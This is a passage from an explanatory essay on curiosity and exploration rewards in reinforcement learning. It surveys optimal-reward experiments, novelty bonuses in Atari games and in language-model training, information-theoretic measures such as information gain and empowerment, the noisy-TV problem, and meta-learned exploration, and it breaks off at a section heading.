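Sorg and colleagues ran the memory experiment for longer and imposed other limits. In one world, two squares in the middle form a dark room where the agent cannot tell where it is. In another, a giant fan blows the agent away from the food, and the agent's model cannot represent the fan's effect. The table gives the food eaten per step.

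| Limit on the agent | Task reward alone | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot remember where it has looked | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Cannot locate itself in the dark room | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Cannot model the wind from the fan | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the memory experiment, the comparison agent keeps track of the corridors it has checked. In the other two worlds, the comparison agent is the best agent that takes the long way around the obstacle. A better reward thus recovered about two thirds of what perfect memory would have gained in the memory experiment, and nearly all of the loss in the other two worlds.

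But the best reward in those two worlds looks very little like curiosity. With the task reward alone, the agent kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward put a weight of −0.963 on errors in the model, so the agent learned to avoid places it could not predict. A small positive weight of 0.047 on rarely tried actions gave it a reason to build a model. The reward tuned for the dark room also worked well in the world with the fan, where an agent using it scored 0.0782.

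In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A recency bonus made no difference at a planning depth of zero, where the bird acted at random whatever its reward was, or at a depth of eight or more, where it could plan a path to the worm from anywhere. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and some birds with it did at least as well as birds without it that planned two steps further.

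The last experiment used a standard test in which an agent swings a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The best reward was the height of the tip minus a small constant, which is a hint about the task and unrelated to novelty.

These experiments are good evidence that bounded agents often need a reward that differs from the task reward. They are weaker evidence for curiosity, which was the best addition under some limits and close to the worst under others. The researchers also chose environments that would expose each limit, and included terms such as recency because they expected them to help. The search found the right weights for those terms, but the researchers had supplied the idea of rewarding novelty.

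### Paying for the search

The comparison so far has left out the computation needed to find a good reward function. Running an agent for a single life of 10,000 steps with each of 54,000 reward functions takes 540 million steps, and the designer could have used that computation for a better planner. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish two claims. Weak mitigation means that some reward would make a bounded agent do better. Strong mitigation means that the agent does better even when finding that reward uses some of its own limited computation.

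To test the stronger claim, they divided an agent into two parts. One part plans using the current reward, and the other adjusts that reward as the agent runs, based on how much task reward results. They compared this agent with an ordinary planner that spent all its time looking further ahead for task reward.

In a small grid with food at the ends of the corridors, the divided agent did better than the ordinary planner when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the designer was better off with the ordinary planner, which acted optimally once it could look 11 steps ahead. In a larger grid, with a planner that samples possible futures, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds.

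When the agents also had to learn how the grid worked, the divided agent did better at every setting tested, partly because rewards for persistent exploration helped it learn faster. In a simulated taxi task, however, the divided agent did well when given a model of the world but poorly when it had to learn one.

The largest test was the board game Othello. At one setting, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per decision, but the divided agent still played better than the ordinary one when both had the same total time. The Othello rewards were for having pieces on particular squares, and some of the rewards in the small grid were for getting closer to the food, so not all of these rewards were for curiosity.

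These results count against MIRI's premise that estimating the value of information is more efficient than having a drive. The premise holds only above the crossover, and which side an agent is on depends on how much computation it has relative to the difficulty of its environment. A modern computer could plan perfectly in Bratman and colleagues' grid but not in a city or a laboratory. In those environments, even an agent far more intelligent than people could be below the crossover, where a cruder method works better.

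Finding a reward also takes less computation per agent if many agents use it. Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation can be enough in practice when a designer finds a good reward once and then uses it for a long time.

### Would a bigger search rediscover curiosity?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares human evolution to a massive search over the designs of learning systems, including their reward functions. He predicts that if people ran a similar search and it produced AGI, the AGI's reward function would include a term for curiosity, because such a term is simple and useful, and even much simpler animals seem to have one. He doesn't expect anyone to build AGI by blind search, but he thinks programmers will write the term in by hand once they find that a system cannot learn well in a complex environment without it.

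Byrnes limits this argument to the early stages of training. A sufficiently intelligent system could read a dull book for information it needed, and he finds it plausible that such a system would no longer need the drive. His position is therefore compatible with much of what MIRI says about a mature superintelligence, and they differ mainly over how a system becomes one.

The 2010 experiments only partly fit his prediction. The search produced something like curiosity when the agent had to keep looking for food it could not see, but mostly caution when there were parts of the world it could not model. A search across many rich environments might well keep some reward for novelty, as even the dark room experiment did, but nobody has run a search close to that scale.

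The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that the comparison with animals is misleading because animals have limits that machines can escape. A kitten has to learn to hunt by playing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, whereas a robot cat could receive a fully trained network on its first day. On this view, curiosity is useful only if the environment is unpredictable, though not hopelessly so, and the agent can remember what it finds and live long enough to benefit from it. Robots that pool their experience need little individual curiosity because each one can learn from what happens to all the others.

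Suppose a thousand agents face the same two slot machines and see one another's results. If every agent has a bonus for trying B, they all play it in the first round and together give up 300 on average. A single trial would have given them the same information, and they would have given up only 0.3 on average. They do not need to plan who goes first, because if each agent follows the ε-greedy rule with ε at 0.1, about 50 of them will happen to play B in the first round.

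Gwern also suggests that a population of robots could explore by Thompson sampling, with each robot committed to one hypothesis about the world. Each would act more like a fanatic than a curious animal, and the others would learn from its success or failure. Human records could replace more of the exploration, since people have already filmed themselves trying many things.

Pooling relaxes limits on experience but leaves some other limits, such as memory, in place. Even if a thousand birds shared everything they knew about the corridors, each would still have to look for its own worm. If none could remember which corridor it had just left, a reward for going somewhere else would help them as much as before. Shared experience is also less useful in situations that no member of the population has met.

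### What a bonus can cost

Designers usually pick a bonus and a weight without solving the optimal reward problem, so they don't get its guarantee. For a long time, researchers tested these bonuses mainly on a collection of Atari video games. In some of the games, especially Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to do many things right before it scores its first point, and novelty bonuses helped a great deal.

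Novelty bonuses did much less well across the whole collection. An earlier study by Taïga and colleagues found that they did not consistently beat simple methods such as the ε-greedy rule. Chen, Hong and colleagues cited this result in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), then ran their own comparison on 61 games. Their bonus came from random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another that never changes. The imitation is poor for unfamiliar scenes and improves as the agent sees them again, so a larger error indicates a more novel scene.

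The probability that an agent with this bonus outscored an agent with the task reward alone was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. The bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge and did harm in James Bond. This was not simply the result of a careless choice of weight, since the researchers had picked the one that worked best across the games. A weight that greatly improved the results in James Bond made them worse in Yars' Revenge. (A method that adjusted the weight automatically raised the probability to 0.65.)

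A small experiment in the same paper shows how the harm occurs. Agents earned task reward for staying at a spot near the top of a map. In a corridor at the bottom, the researchers placed red dots at new random positions in every round. The dots gave no task reward, but the agent with the bonus kept going to see each new arrangement and scored lower than an agent without the bonus.

### Curiosity bonuses in language models

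Since 2025, researchers have also tried using bonuses like those in the Atari experiments to train language models. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, usually in mathematics, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the solutions that passed more probable. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that intermediate steps receive no reward, so the model has to produce a complete correct solution before it can begin to learn.

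Here the number of attempts is limited. If a model uses a particular successful method once in 10,000 attempts, and it makes 16 attempts at a time, about one group in 625 will include that method. A bonus for unusual solutions could make it turn up sooner. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen efforts to improve exploration in this setting. Some reward a model for being less certain of its next word, and others reward rare answers or solutions that differ in meaning from the rest.

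In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) obtained one of the clearer gains by training a 4-billion-parameter model with a bonus for solutions to which it assigned low probability. It averaged 50.6 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for the same training without the bonus. The model with the bonus learned more slowly at first but later overtook the other.

The gain depended on removing the bonus during training. When the researchers kept its weight constant, the average was 48.2, the same as without the bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly. They also capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, because a model might otherwise learn to write improbable text of poor quality. They tried to count how often the model had used each kind of solution, but this failed because their method put most solutions into the same few groups.

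Other trials had less success. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a model that answers questions by looking up passages of text. The model received a small bonus whenever it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. After training, it could solve four new problems but could no longer solve three that it could solve before. Training on the task reward alone produced a larger net gain. The original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches on each problem, so a bonus could add little variety.

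In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training gave a bonus only to correct solutions that were unlikely under a frozen copy of the starting model. The trained model recovered some of its ability to try an approach and abandon it, but it did less straightforward calculating and checking. In small pilot runs, some bonuses based on the model's uncertainty produced a worse model than training without any bonus.

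A bonus can also do damage that the task reward does not measure. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, added an RND bonus to a standard training method for mathematics. The solutions became more varied, but accuracy in mathematics was slightly lower than with the standard method alone. The model also did worse on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions than it had before training. The reward did not measure these losses because it depended only on answers to mathematics problems. The losses were modest, but the models were small, and the researchers suspect that longer and larger training runs would do more harm.

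To address this, the researchers gave the drive to a separate model, the "explorer". It receives a novelty bonus only for correct solutions, because rewarding every solution in earlier trials had produced novel but useless ones. The researchers then discard solutions that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and keep the shortest remaining one for each problem. A second model, the "student", learns from up to 500 of these solutions and then trains on the task reward alone.

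The student did better in mathematics than a model trained by the standard method for the same total number of steps, and better even than one trained for four times as many. It also avoided the losses in general ability. Leaving out either the filtering or the final training brought its score on a competition test slightly below that of the standard method. The student benefits from the explorer's search for novelty, although its own reward has no term for novelty.

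## What a built-in drive can reward

A designer who wants a curious agent has to measure curiosity as a number, and the bonuses described so far do this in quite different ways. The agent maximizes whatever the formula measures, so two formulas that sound similar can produce very different behavior.

### Five quantities

Rarity is the easiest to compute. The agent counts how often it has met each situation and earns less each time:

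rarity reward = 1/√N

Here N is the number of visits, including the present one. A robot earns 1 the first time it enters a room, 1/2 the fourth time and 1/10 the hundredth. Exact counts are useless if no two camera images are identical, because every image is then new. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced the pseudo-count to deal with this, and Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use a simple version of it:

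pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

A pseudo-count is calculated from how much a predictor's probability for an image would rise if it were trained on that image once more. If the probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9, so the agent treats the image as one it has seen about nine times. A big rise means the image is still unfamiliar.

Surprise is the error in the agent's prediction of what happens next. If the agent predicts a position or an image, the error is the distance between the prediction and the result. If it predicts probabilities, the usual measure is:

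surprise reward = −log₂ q

Here q is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. The unit is the bit. A result with a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives 0 bits.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress, which is how much better the agent's predictions become. In his later version, the agent compresses its record of everything it has experienced, and it earns reward when it finds a shorter description:

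compression progress = length with the old compressor − length with the new one

The old and new description lengths are both for the same record. Suppose a robot has stored 1,000 readings from a blinking light as 1,000 bits and then notices that the light alternates between on and off. If the new description takes 20 bits, the robot receives a reward of 980, the number of bits saved.

Information gain requires the agent to assign probabilities to hypotheses about how the world works. Its uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, and the reward is the reduction:

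information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

An observation that narrows eight equally likely hypotheses to two lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 1, so it earns 2 bits.

Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe later:

empowerment = max I(actions; later observation)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that the observation would reveal to an onlooker about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* that in a world without chance, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. On open floor, a robot that can wait or move in four directions can reach five squares in one step, which gives about 2.3 bits. At the end of a dead-end corridor,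 it can only wait or leave, which gives 1 bit.

Empowerment depends on how far ahead the robot looks. In the grid that Schneider and colleagues used, 32 steps were enough to get from almost anywhere to almost anywhere else, so nearly every square had the same empowerment and the reward gave the agent no direction. To address this, they add up the empowerment for many horizons, giving less weight to the longer ones. Unlike the other four quantities, empowerment does not depend on what the agent has already experienced, so an open floor gives the same 2.3 bits on the thousandth visit as on the first.

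### The noisy television

Suppose the delivery robot enters a room with a television that shows one of four pictures at each step, each with probability 1/4. The robot's model already includes these probabilities. The room also has a wall switch that the robot has never tried, and the model assigns equal probability to the switch controlling the lights and to it doing nothing.

Each random picture on the television has a surprise of 2 bits, so a robot rewarded for surprise receives 200 bits by watching for 100 steps. It learns nothing about how the world works, because it already predicts the random pictures as well as possible. The first press of the switch gives 1 bit of surprise and 1 bit of information, and later presses give neither. The robot never presses the switch, because a step spent watching television gives twice the reward of the first press.

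Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Rarity rewards have a milder form of it when there are only a few pictures. Watching the four pictures for 100 steps earns a total reward of about 34, versus about 19 for staring at a blank wall. With a million possible pictures, nearly every one is new, and the total is close to 100. The red dots that distracted the RND agent from its task had much the same effect.

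In principle, a robot rewarded for learning progress won't get stuck watching random pictures on a television, because it can't get better at predicting pure chance. A robot rewarded for empowerment won't either, as long as it can't influence the pictures. But if it had a remote control with four channels, each showing its own fixed picture, it would get 2 bits of empowerment at every step, even with nothing left to learn about the television.

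Information gain separates the television from the switch most clearly. Before acting, an agent can estimate what an observation will teach it:

expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average H(each hypothesis's prediction)

For the switch, the two hypotheses together predict light or no light with equal probability, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Each hypothesis on its own predicts one result with certainty, so the second term is 0 and the expected gain is 1 bit. For the television, every hypothesis predicts the same four equally likely pictures, so both terms are 2 bits and the expected gain is 0.

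*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains however much data the agent collects. Large neural networks don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses, so designers often train several networks on the same experience and treat each as a hypothesis. The agent's reward is its expected information gain, measured by how much the networks' predictions disagree. If a television shows four pictures at random, the networks should all make the same prediction after enough viewing, and the reward for watching disappears.

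### Bonuses that fade

An agent that has learned how its world works has no more information to gain, so a designer should not have to remove an information bonus partway through training. Dai and colleagues did this with a different kind of bonus, which rewarded improbable solutions.

Caron and colleagues proved that a reward for information gain fades as the agent learns, under certain conditions. In their setting, the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If its prior does not rule out the true function, and the data are enough to distinguish that function from the alternatives, the information gain from any given kind of step tends to zero as data accumulate. The agent's value for each policy then approaches that policy's value under the task reward alone. A reward for surprise has no such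 guarantee, because noise can keep the prediction error high forever.

The guarantee does not say that the bonus fades quickly. Under further assumptions, Caron and colleagues show that it shrinks in proportion to:

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

Here n is the number of observations, d is the combined number of state and action dimensions, and α describes how smooth the unknown function is. If α is 2, the agent needs 1,000 times as much data to make the bonus ten times smaller in two dimensions, and ten million times as much in ten dimensions. This rate applies when the agent doesn't choose where to look, so a curious agent may do better.

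The researchers also measured three possible bonuses in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added noise to the car's movement, either equally everywhere or more strongly at high speed and near the bottom of the valley, and had the car drive at random. Expected information gain fell toward zero in both versions. Prediction error and the entropy of the predictions, which is the surprise the agent expects, leveled off at higher values. The entropy was also higher in the version with uneven noise, and the noise alone accounted for the difference.

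Agents then planned ahead with a bonus for either information or entropy, and had 1,000 steps to reach the goal. Those rewarded for information succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with even noise and 18 of 20 with uneven noise. Those rewarded for entropy succeeded in 10 of 20 runs with even noise and 8 of 20 with uneven noise.

The information bonus was not enough by itself. With even noise, an agent that had the bonus but learned only from steps it had already taken never reached the goal in time. In a separate set of mazes, planning without the bonus also helped very little. This bonus worked together with planning, whereas the bonus in the slot-machine example replaced it, letting a one-step planner try the second machine. The method also took a lot of computation, because the agent had to maintain a model of the world and simulate many possible futures. Caron and colleagues recommend it for cases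 where each real step takes a lot of resources, and say that simpler bonuses may be good enough when data are easy to collect.

A bonus for learning how the world works fades as the agent learns. This is a drawback for an agent like the worm-hunting bird, which has to keep exploring all its life. The bird is uncertain where the worm is now, and the bonus does not reward finding that out.

### Agents that want only knowledge

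Information gain normally supplements a task reward. Laurent Orseau, who proved that AIXI can stop exploring too early, removed the task reward in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), which proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Unlike AIXI, this agent doesn't need anyone or anything to supply its rewards.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the idea of a knowledge-seeking agent to environments that involve chance. Its agent, KL-KSA, picks the policy with the highest expected information gain about which environment it is in. The agent's prior can be as broad as AIXI's, but then no computer could run it. KL-KSA is an especially pure example of a built-in drive because information gain is its entire objective.

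The choice of formula matters when the world involves chance. Without chance, every hypothesis predicts a single result, so the second term in the formula for expected information gain is always zero. Expected surprise and expected information gain are then equal, and an agent can safely seek either. They differ once the world contains something like a noisy television. Orseau and colleagues showed that KL-KSA does not count noise as information, whereas knowledge-seeking agents with a surprise reward are attracted to it.

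They also proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. This avoidance follows from its drive to learn, since an agent stuck in a trap soon has nothing left to learn.

The slot machines show how KL-KSA differs from an agent that explores only when doing so serves an ordinary goal. Suppose both agents assign a probability of 0.001 to machine B being good. An agent that maximizes money won't try B unless it has more than 999 rounds to play. KL-KSA expects to gain about 0.011 bits of information from B and none from A, whose payment it already knows, so it tries B at once. A bad prior therefore does it much less harm. After that pull, it has nothing more to learn and no preference between the machines, even if B pays 1 every round.

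A reward for information gain also weights every bit equally. If a jar is equally likely to hold any number of beans from 1 to 1,024, counting them gives 10 bits, while finding out which of two equally promising corridors is shorter gives 1 bit. The second fact is worth more to a robot delivering parcels, but the reward ranks the bean count higher, even if getting at the jar would harm someone. A designer can reduce the problem by restricting the hypotheses to matters that affect the task, but deciding what affects the task is a large part of the value-of-information calculation.

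### The alarm

The noisy television example shows that an agent can earn reward without learning. Viteri and colleagues asked whether maximizing a given reward leads an agent to the most informative experience available, and they built one small environment in which several common rewards fail to do this.

A machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect or play. If the agent inspects, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If the agent plays, it gets no report, but the display stays on and responds to two buttons. Each button produces its own digit in a random color. The agent knows in advance exactly how the display works. In both modes, it also observes at every second step whether the alarm is ringing.

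Comparing what two agents have learned is difficult when they have seen different things. The criterion that Viteri and colleagues use is whether one agent's record could be converted into a convincing fake of the other's. Whoever does the conversion can use random numbers but doesn't know which possible world the agent is in, and the fake has to match in all of them:

error = min over conversions of [max over worlds of (difference between the fake and real records)]

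One agent has explored strictly better than another if its record can imitate the other's as closely as anyone likes, but not the reverse. The first agent may take longer to collect its record. The difference between two kinds of record is the largest gap, across all events, between an event's probability under one and its probability under the other.

The inspector can pass this test by inventing button presses, generating digits and colors by the known rule, and copying in what it observed of the alarm. The player can't fake the inspector's record, because that record begins with a correct report on whether the alarm will ever ring. However long the player has heard nothing, its record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any method of faking the report therefore gives the same answers in both cases, and must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. An agent that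 inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2, which is 0 for the inspector and 1/2 for the player.

Even so, each of three familiar rewards favors playing:

- Under a rarity reward, the inspector sees the same blank display and silent alarm almost every time, so its counts grow quickly. Over 10,000 steps it earns at most about 201. A player that keeps pressing one button earns about 337, because its observations are spread over more labels. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest reward skips the inspection.
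- Under a surprise reward, the two agents start level. The inspector's first observation contains the report and a random color, and the player's is one of four random labels, so each gives 2 bits. After that the player gets 1 bit from the random color whenever it looks at the display, and the inspector gets none. The player even gets more surprise from the alarm, about 2 bits in total compared with 1, because it knows less about when the alarm will ring.
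- Under an empowerment reward, the player can always choose which digit appears. That gives 1 bit at every second step, and the inspector gets nothing. Looking further ahead does not change this.

Caring more about the future doesn't help with surprise or empowerment, since the player comes out ahead for every discount factor below 1.

The criterion is strict. In the example, the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm will never ring, 1/4 that it will ring at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After hearing nothing ten times in a row, the agent therefore puts the chance of a later alarm at only 1 in 1,025. On average it has learned nearly everything the inspector knows, and it fails in the unlikely worlds where the alarm comes very late. The example is better evidence about what these drives reward than about how much an agent would lose in practice.

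The loss is clearer in some other small worlds from the same paper, where the agent learns an unknown bit at the start or never learns it. One reward of this kind, the maximum occupancy principle, favors variety in both actions and results. In its test world, one action reveals the bit, and the other sends the agent to one of two places at random. The agent scores highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so it reads the bit only a third of the time. With a reward for spreading visits evenly over all states, the agent never reads the bit.

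Compression progress has a subtler problem. Imagine a machine with two buttons. One shows a fixed but unknown fact about the world, as a 0 or a 1, and the other shows the result of a coin toss. After the first press, the machine repeats the resulting digit forever. Either button produces a record of one repeated digit, so a compressor with no information about which button is which has no basis for scoring one record above the other. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any such compressor, the buttons can be wired so that an agent with the highest possible reward can end up with the coin toss. They don't settle what happens when the compressor has information about the wiring. One could also object that the result of the coin toss is worth knowing, since it determines everything the agent will ever see.

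### When information gain works, and when it fails

In the alarm environment, a reward for information gain favors inspection whenever the agent discounts the future or has a fixed number of steps. An agent that inspects gets 1 bit immediately and expects 1 more from watching the alarm, while an agent that plays expects 2 bits from the alarm alone but gets them later.

That advantage comes only from timing. If the agent adds up all the information it will ever get, with no discount and no time limit, every policy earns 2 bits, so the reward no longer distinguishes inspecting from playing.

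Small changes to the formula can also spoil it. Orseau and colleagues considered rewarding the agent for how far its beliefs move, measured, for instance, by the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. Viteri and colleagues tested this with sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. The agent's first choice determines whether it sees all four bits at once, or only three of them, one at a time.

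| Reward, with no discount | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in beliefs (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in beliefs | 1.875 | 3 |

Each single bit rules out half of the remaining worlds, which lose a total probability of 1/2 while the others gain 1/2, so the absolute change is 1 each time. Revealing everything in one step changes the beliefs by only 1.875, so the agent gets more reward by learning fewer bits one at a time. Information gain avoids this problem because the steps always add up to the total reduction in uncertainty, whatever route the agent takes. The same is true on average of the Brier reward. KL-KSA's guarantee that it can predict the results of actions it does not take would not recover the fourth bit either, because it covers only actions the agent can still take from its current position.

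Viteri and colleagues also prove a positive result. If there are finitely many possible worlds, and the agent gives each of them some probability at the start, then total information gain without a discount is higher whenever one policy explores strictly better than another. The same holds for the Brier reward. The reason is that no world is then too unlikely to matter. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in any one of them. In the alarm environment there are infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so a tiny average error can hide a large one. (AI systems contributed to the proofs throughout, and the researchers supply versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.)

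For other cases they construct a new score. It lists experiments that an agent could have done from the start and subtracts a weighted penalty for each one that its record can't imitate:

score = 1 − Σ weight × error

This score is higher for every strict improvement in exploration, however many worlds there are, but no algorithm can compute it for every policy. A policy might wait until some computer program halts and only then ask the machine for the answer. Scoring this policy correctly would reveal whether the program ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The same problem affects any score that meets the criterion and ranks asking at once above never asking.

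A short version can be computed in small worlds, and Viteri and colleagues tried it on 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds. They designed seven sets by hand, including one with two noisy sensors to choose between, and generated the other fifteen at random. For each set, they calculated the best policy under each of several rewards and checked whether that policy's record could imitate six reference records of three steps each, with an error of at most 0.02. The table gives the number of sets in which the policy's record could imitate all six.

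| What the policy maximizes or minimizes | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Rarity reward | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average imitation error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Largest imitation error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

With five steps, the policies that directly minimized imitation error did best, and a rarity reward did little better than random actions. But the ranking depends on how exact the imitation has to be. When the researchers allowed an error of 0.05, information gain lost almost all of its advantage, with a five-step figure of 13 compared with 12 for both rarity and random actions.

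The new score has not yet been shown to work well as a practical reward. In an earlier test on ten sets of worlds, a version of it tied with the Brier reward on five and did worse on the other five. The researchers designed the later comparison after looking at the 22 cases, and they did not give the methods equal computation. They do not claim that the new score is better in general.

They also analyze only policies that are already optimal for their reward, not the training process. A real agent may never find the optimal policy. It may also try the inspection many times during training, and its training record would then contain evidence it would never have collected by following its final policy.

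## Curiosity that emerges from training on other goals

A designer can leave out all of these formulas and reward only the task. If exploring helps an agent do its tasks, training may strengthen exploration without rewarding it directly. The most direct way to do this is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent over many tasks.

### How task reward can teach exploration

Suppose a designer trains an agent on thousands of 100-round games with slot machines A and B. B is again good in a fifth of the games and a dud in the rest. At first, the agent chooses at random.

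In some games the agent happens to try B early, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise returns to A. It earns more on average in these games than in games it spends entirely on A. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat choices that led to a high total, so it gradually learns to try B at the start of every game, even though its only reward is still money.

This works only if the situation repeats. If each game lasted one round, B would pay 0.2 on average and A would pay 0.5, so training would teach the agent to avoid B. The agent also needs a memory of earlier rounds. Without one, it can only choose B at some fixed rate q, which earns 0.5 − 0.3q a round, so it does best by never choosing B. Finally, the training method has to give early choices credit for later gains. If each choice gets credit only for the payout in the same round, trying B looks like a loss of 0.3.

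An agent that meets all three conditions can learn to behave much like the Bayes-adaptive planner described earlier. The mix of training games takes the place of the prior, because training raises the average payout over that mix. The planner calculates the value of a trial when it has to choose, whereas the trained agent does most of its computation during the training games and can then follow a simple rule, such as "try B once, then keep whichever machine pays more".

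*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes early versions of this method by Duan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. A network went through two episodes, or complete runs, in the same environment and kept its memory between them. Training counted only the reward from the second episode, so the network learned to use the first to explore.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

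Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested these three conditions by removing each in turn. They trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action from a record of its recent experience. The model could normally read 1,024 tokens (the small units that make up its input) at once, and this limit set the size of its memory. The training objective contained no exploration bonus.

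One test used three slot machines, each with unknown odds of paying out. The odds stayed fixed during an episode, but after each episode there was some chance that new odds would replace them. The researchers varied this chance so that the odds lasted 30, 10, 3 or 1 episodes on average.

The other test was Frozen Lake, a small grid with a start, a goal and several holes. Reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t, so a five-step route was worth 0.2 and a ten-step route 0.1. The grid also stayed the same for a random number of episodes.

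Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that random actions average 0 and an agent that already knows the best actions averages 1.

| Average episodes before a change | ε-greedy, slot machines | Thompson sampling, slot machines | Trained agent, slot machines | Trained agent, gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
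| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

When the odds changed after every episode, nothing the agent learned in one episode could help it in later ones. Its score of 0.043 has a margin of error of 0.130, so it did not do measurably better than chance. The agent's win over Thompson sampling at 30 episodes is less impressive because Thompson sampling is designed for very long games, and other methods can beat it in short ones.

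Reducing the memory had a similar effect. These scores are for an average of 30 episodes:

| Memory in tokens | Slot machines | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not tested |

The gridworld agent needed more memory because each episode took up more tokens. With slot machines, agents with a memory of 256 tokens did better than those with 1,024, possibly because the researchers kept the number of tokens in each training batch constant, so agents with shorter memories learned from more separate streams of experience at a time.

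In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the credit for later episodes to zero, which should have left the agent with no reason to gather information. With slot machines, the agent still appeared to explore, and the researchers report no appreciable loss of performance, though they give no score. In the gridworld, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, so credit for later episodes mattered there.

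The researchers suggest that the agent was doing something like Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random and acting on it. A network trained in this way should estimate each machine's average payout, but a language model's estimates can also vary erratically with the details of a long record. If they vary roughly as much as the agent's uncertainty warrants, picking the machine with the highest estimate resembles Thompson sampling. In support, the researchers ran the agent repeatedly on the same machines with different random records. Its choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. They say this mechanism has no theoretical proof.

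Another, simpler explanation is that an agent can explore while maximizing only its next payout. Suppose every machine's chance of paying out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An untried machine then has an expected payout of 1/2, and one that fails on its first try drops to 1/3, so the agent will leave the failed machine and try a new one. This happens because an untried machine looks as good as an average one. If the choice were between machines A and B, and B looked worse from the start, the same agent would never try B.

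### Where the randomness came from

The paper's title overstates what the experiments show. Rentschler and Roberts generated all the training data by taking actions uniformly at random, so their agent learned from very thorough exploration that it had not done itself. An agent that gathered its own data and settled on machine A early would have had no games from which to learn that trying B can increase its reward. The experiments show that an agent can learn from task reward alone when to explore, provided its data already contain enough exploration.

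The tests have a similar problem. Before each one, the researchers filled the agent's memory with a record of random actions, but they do not say whether those actions were taken on the machines the agent was about to play. If they were, the agent started with some evidence about every machine and could score well by choosing the one that looked best. If the actions were taken on other machines, differences between the records could still have caused much of the variation in the agent's first choices.

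Neither problem undoes the results for repetition and memory. Random training data did not help the agent when the odds changed after every episode, so what it learned did depend on tasks that repeat. But the score measures total reward rather than willingness to give up reward for information, so it can't fully separate good exploration from good use of what the agent already remembered.

The agent also explored the gridworld less than one might expect from its score. Over ten trials on one map, it spent 85% of its steps in the first three episodes on the starting square and the square next to it, and still spent 73% there from the eighth episode on. Some agents never found the goal, and others found it early by luck and stopped exploring. The agents that failed worst kept walking into walls.

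### Several attempts at the same task

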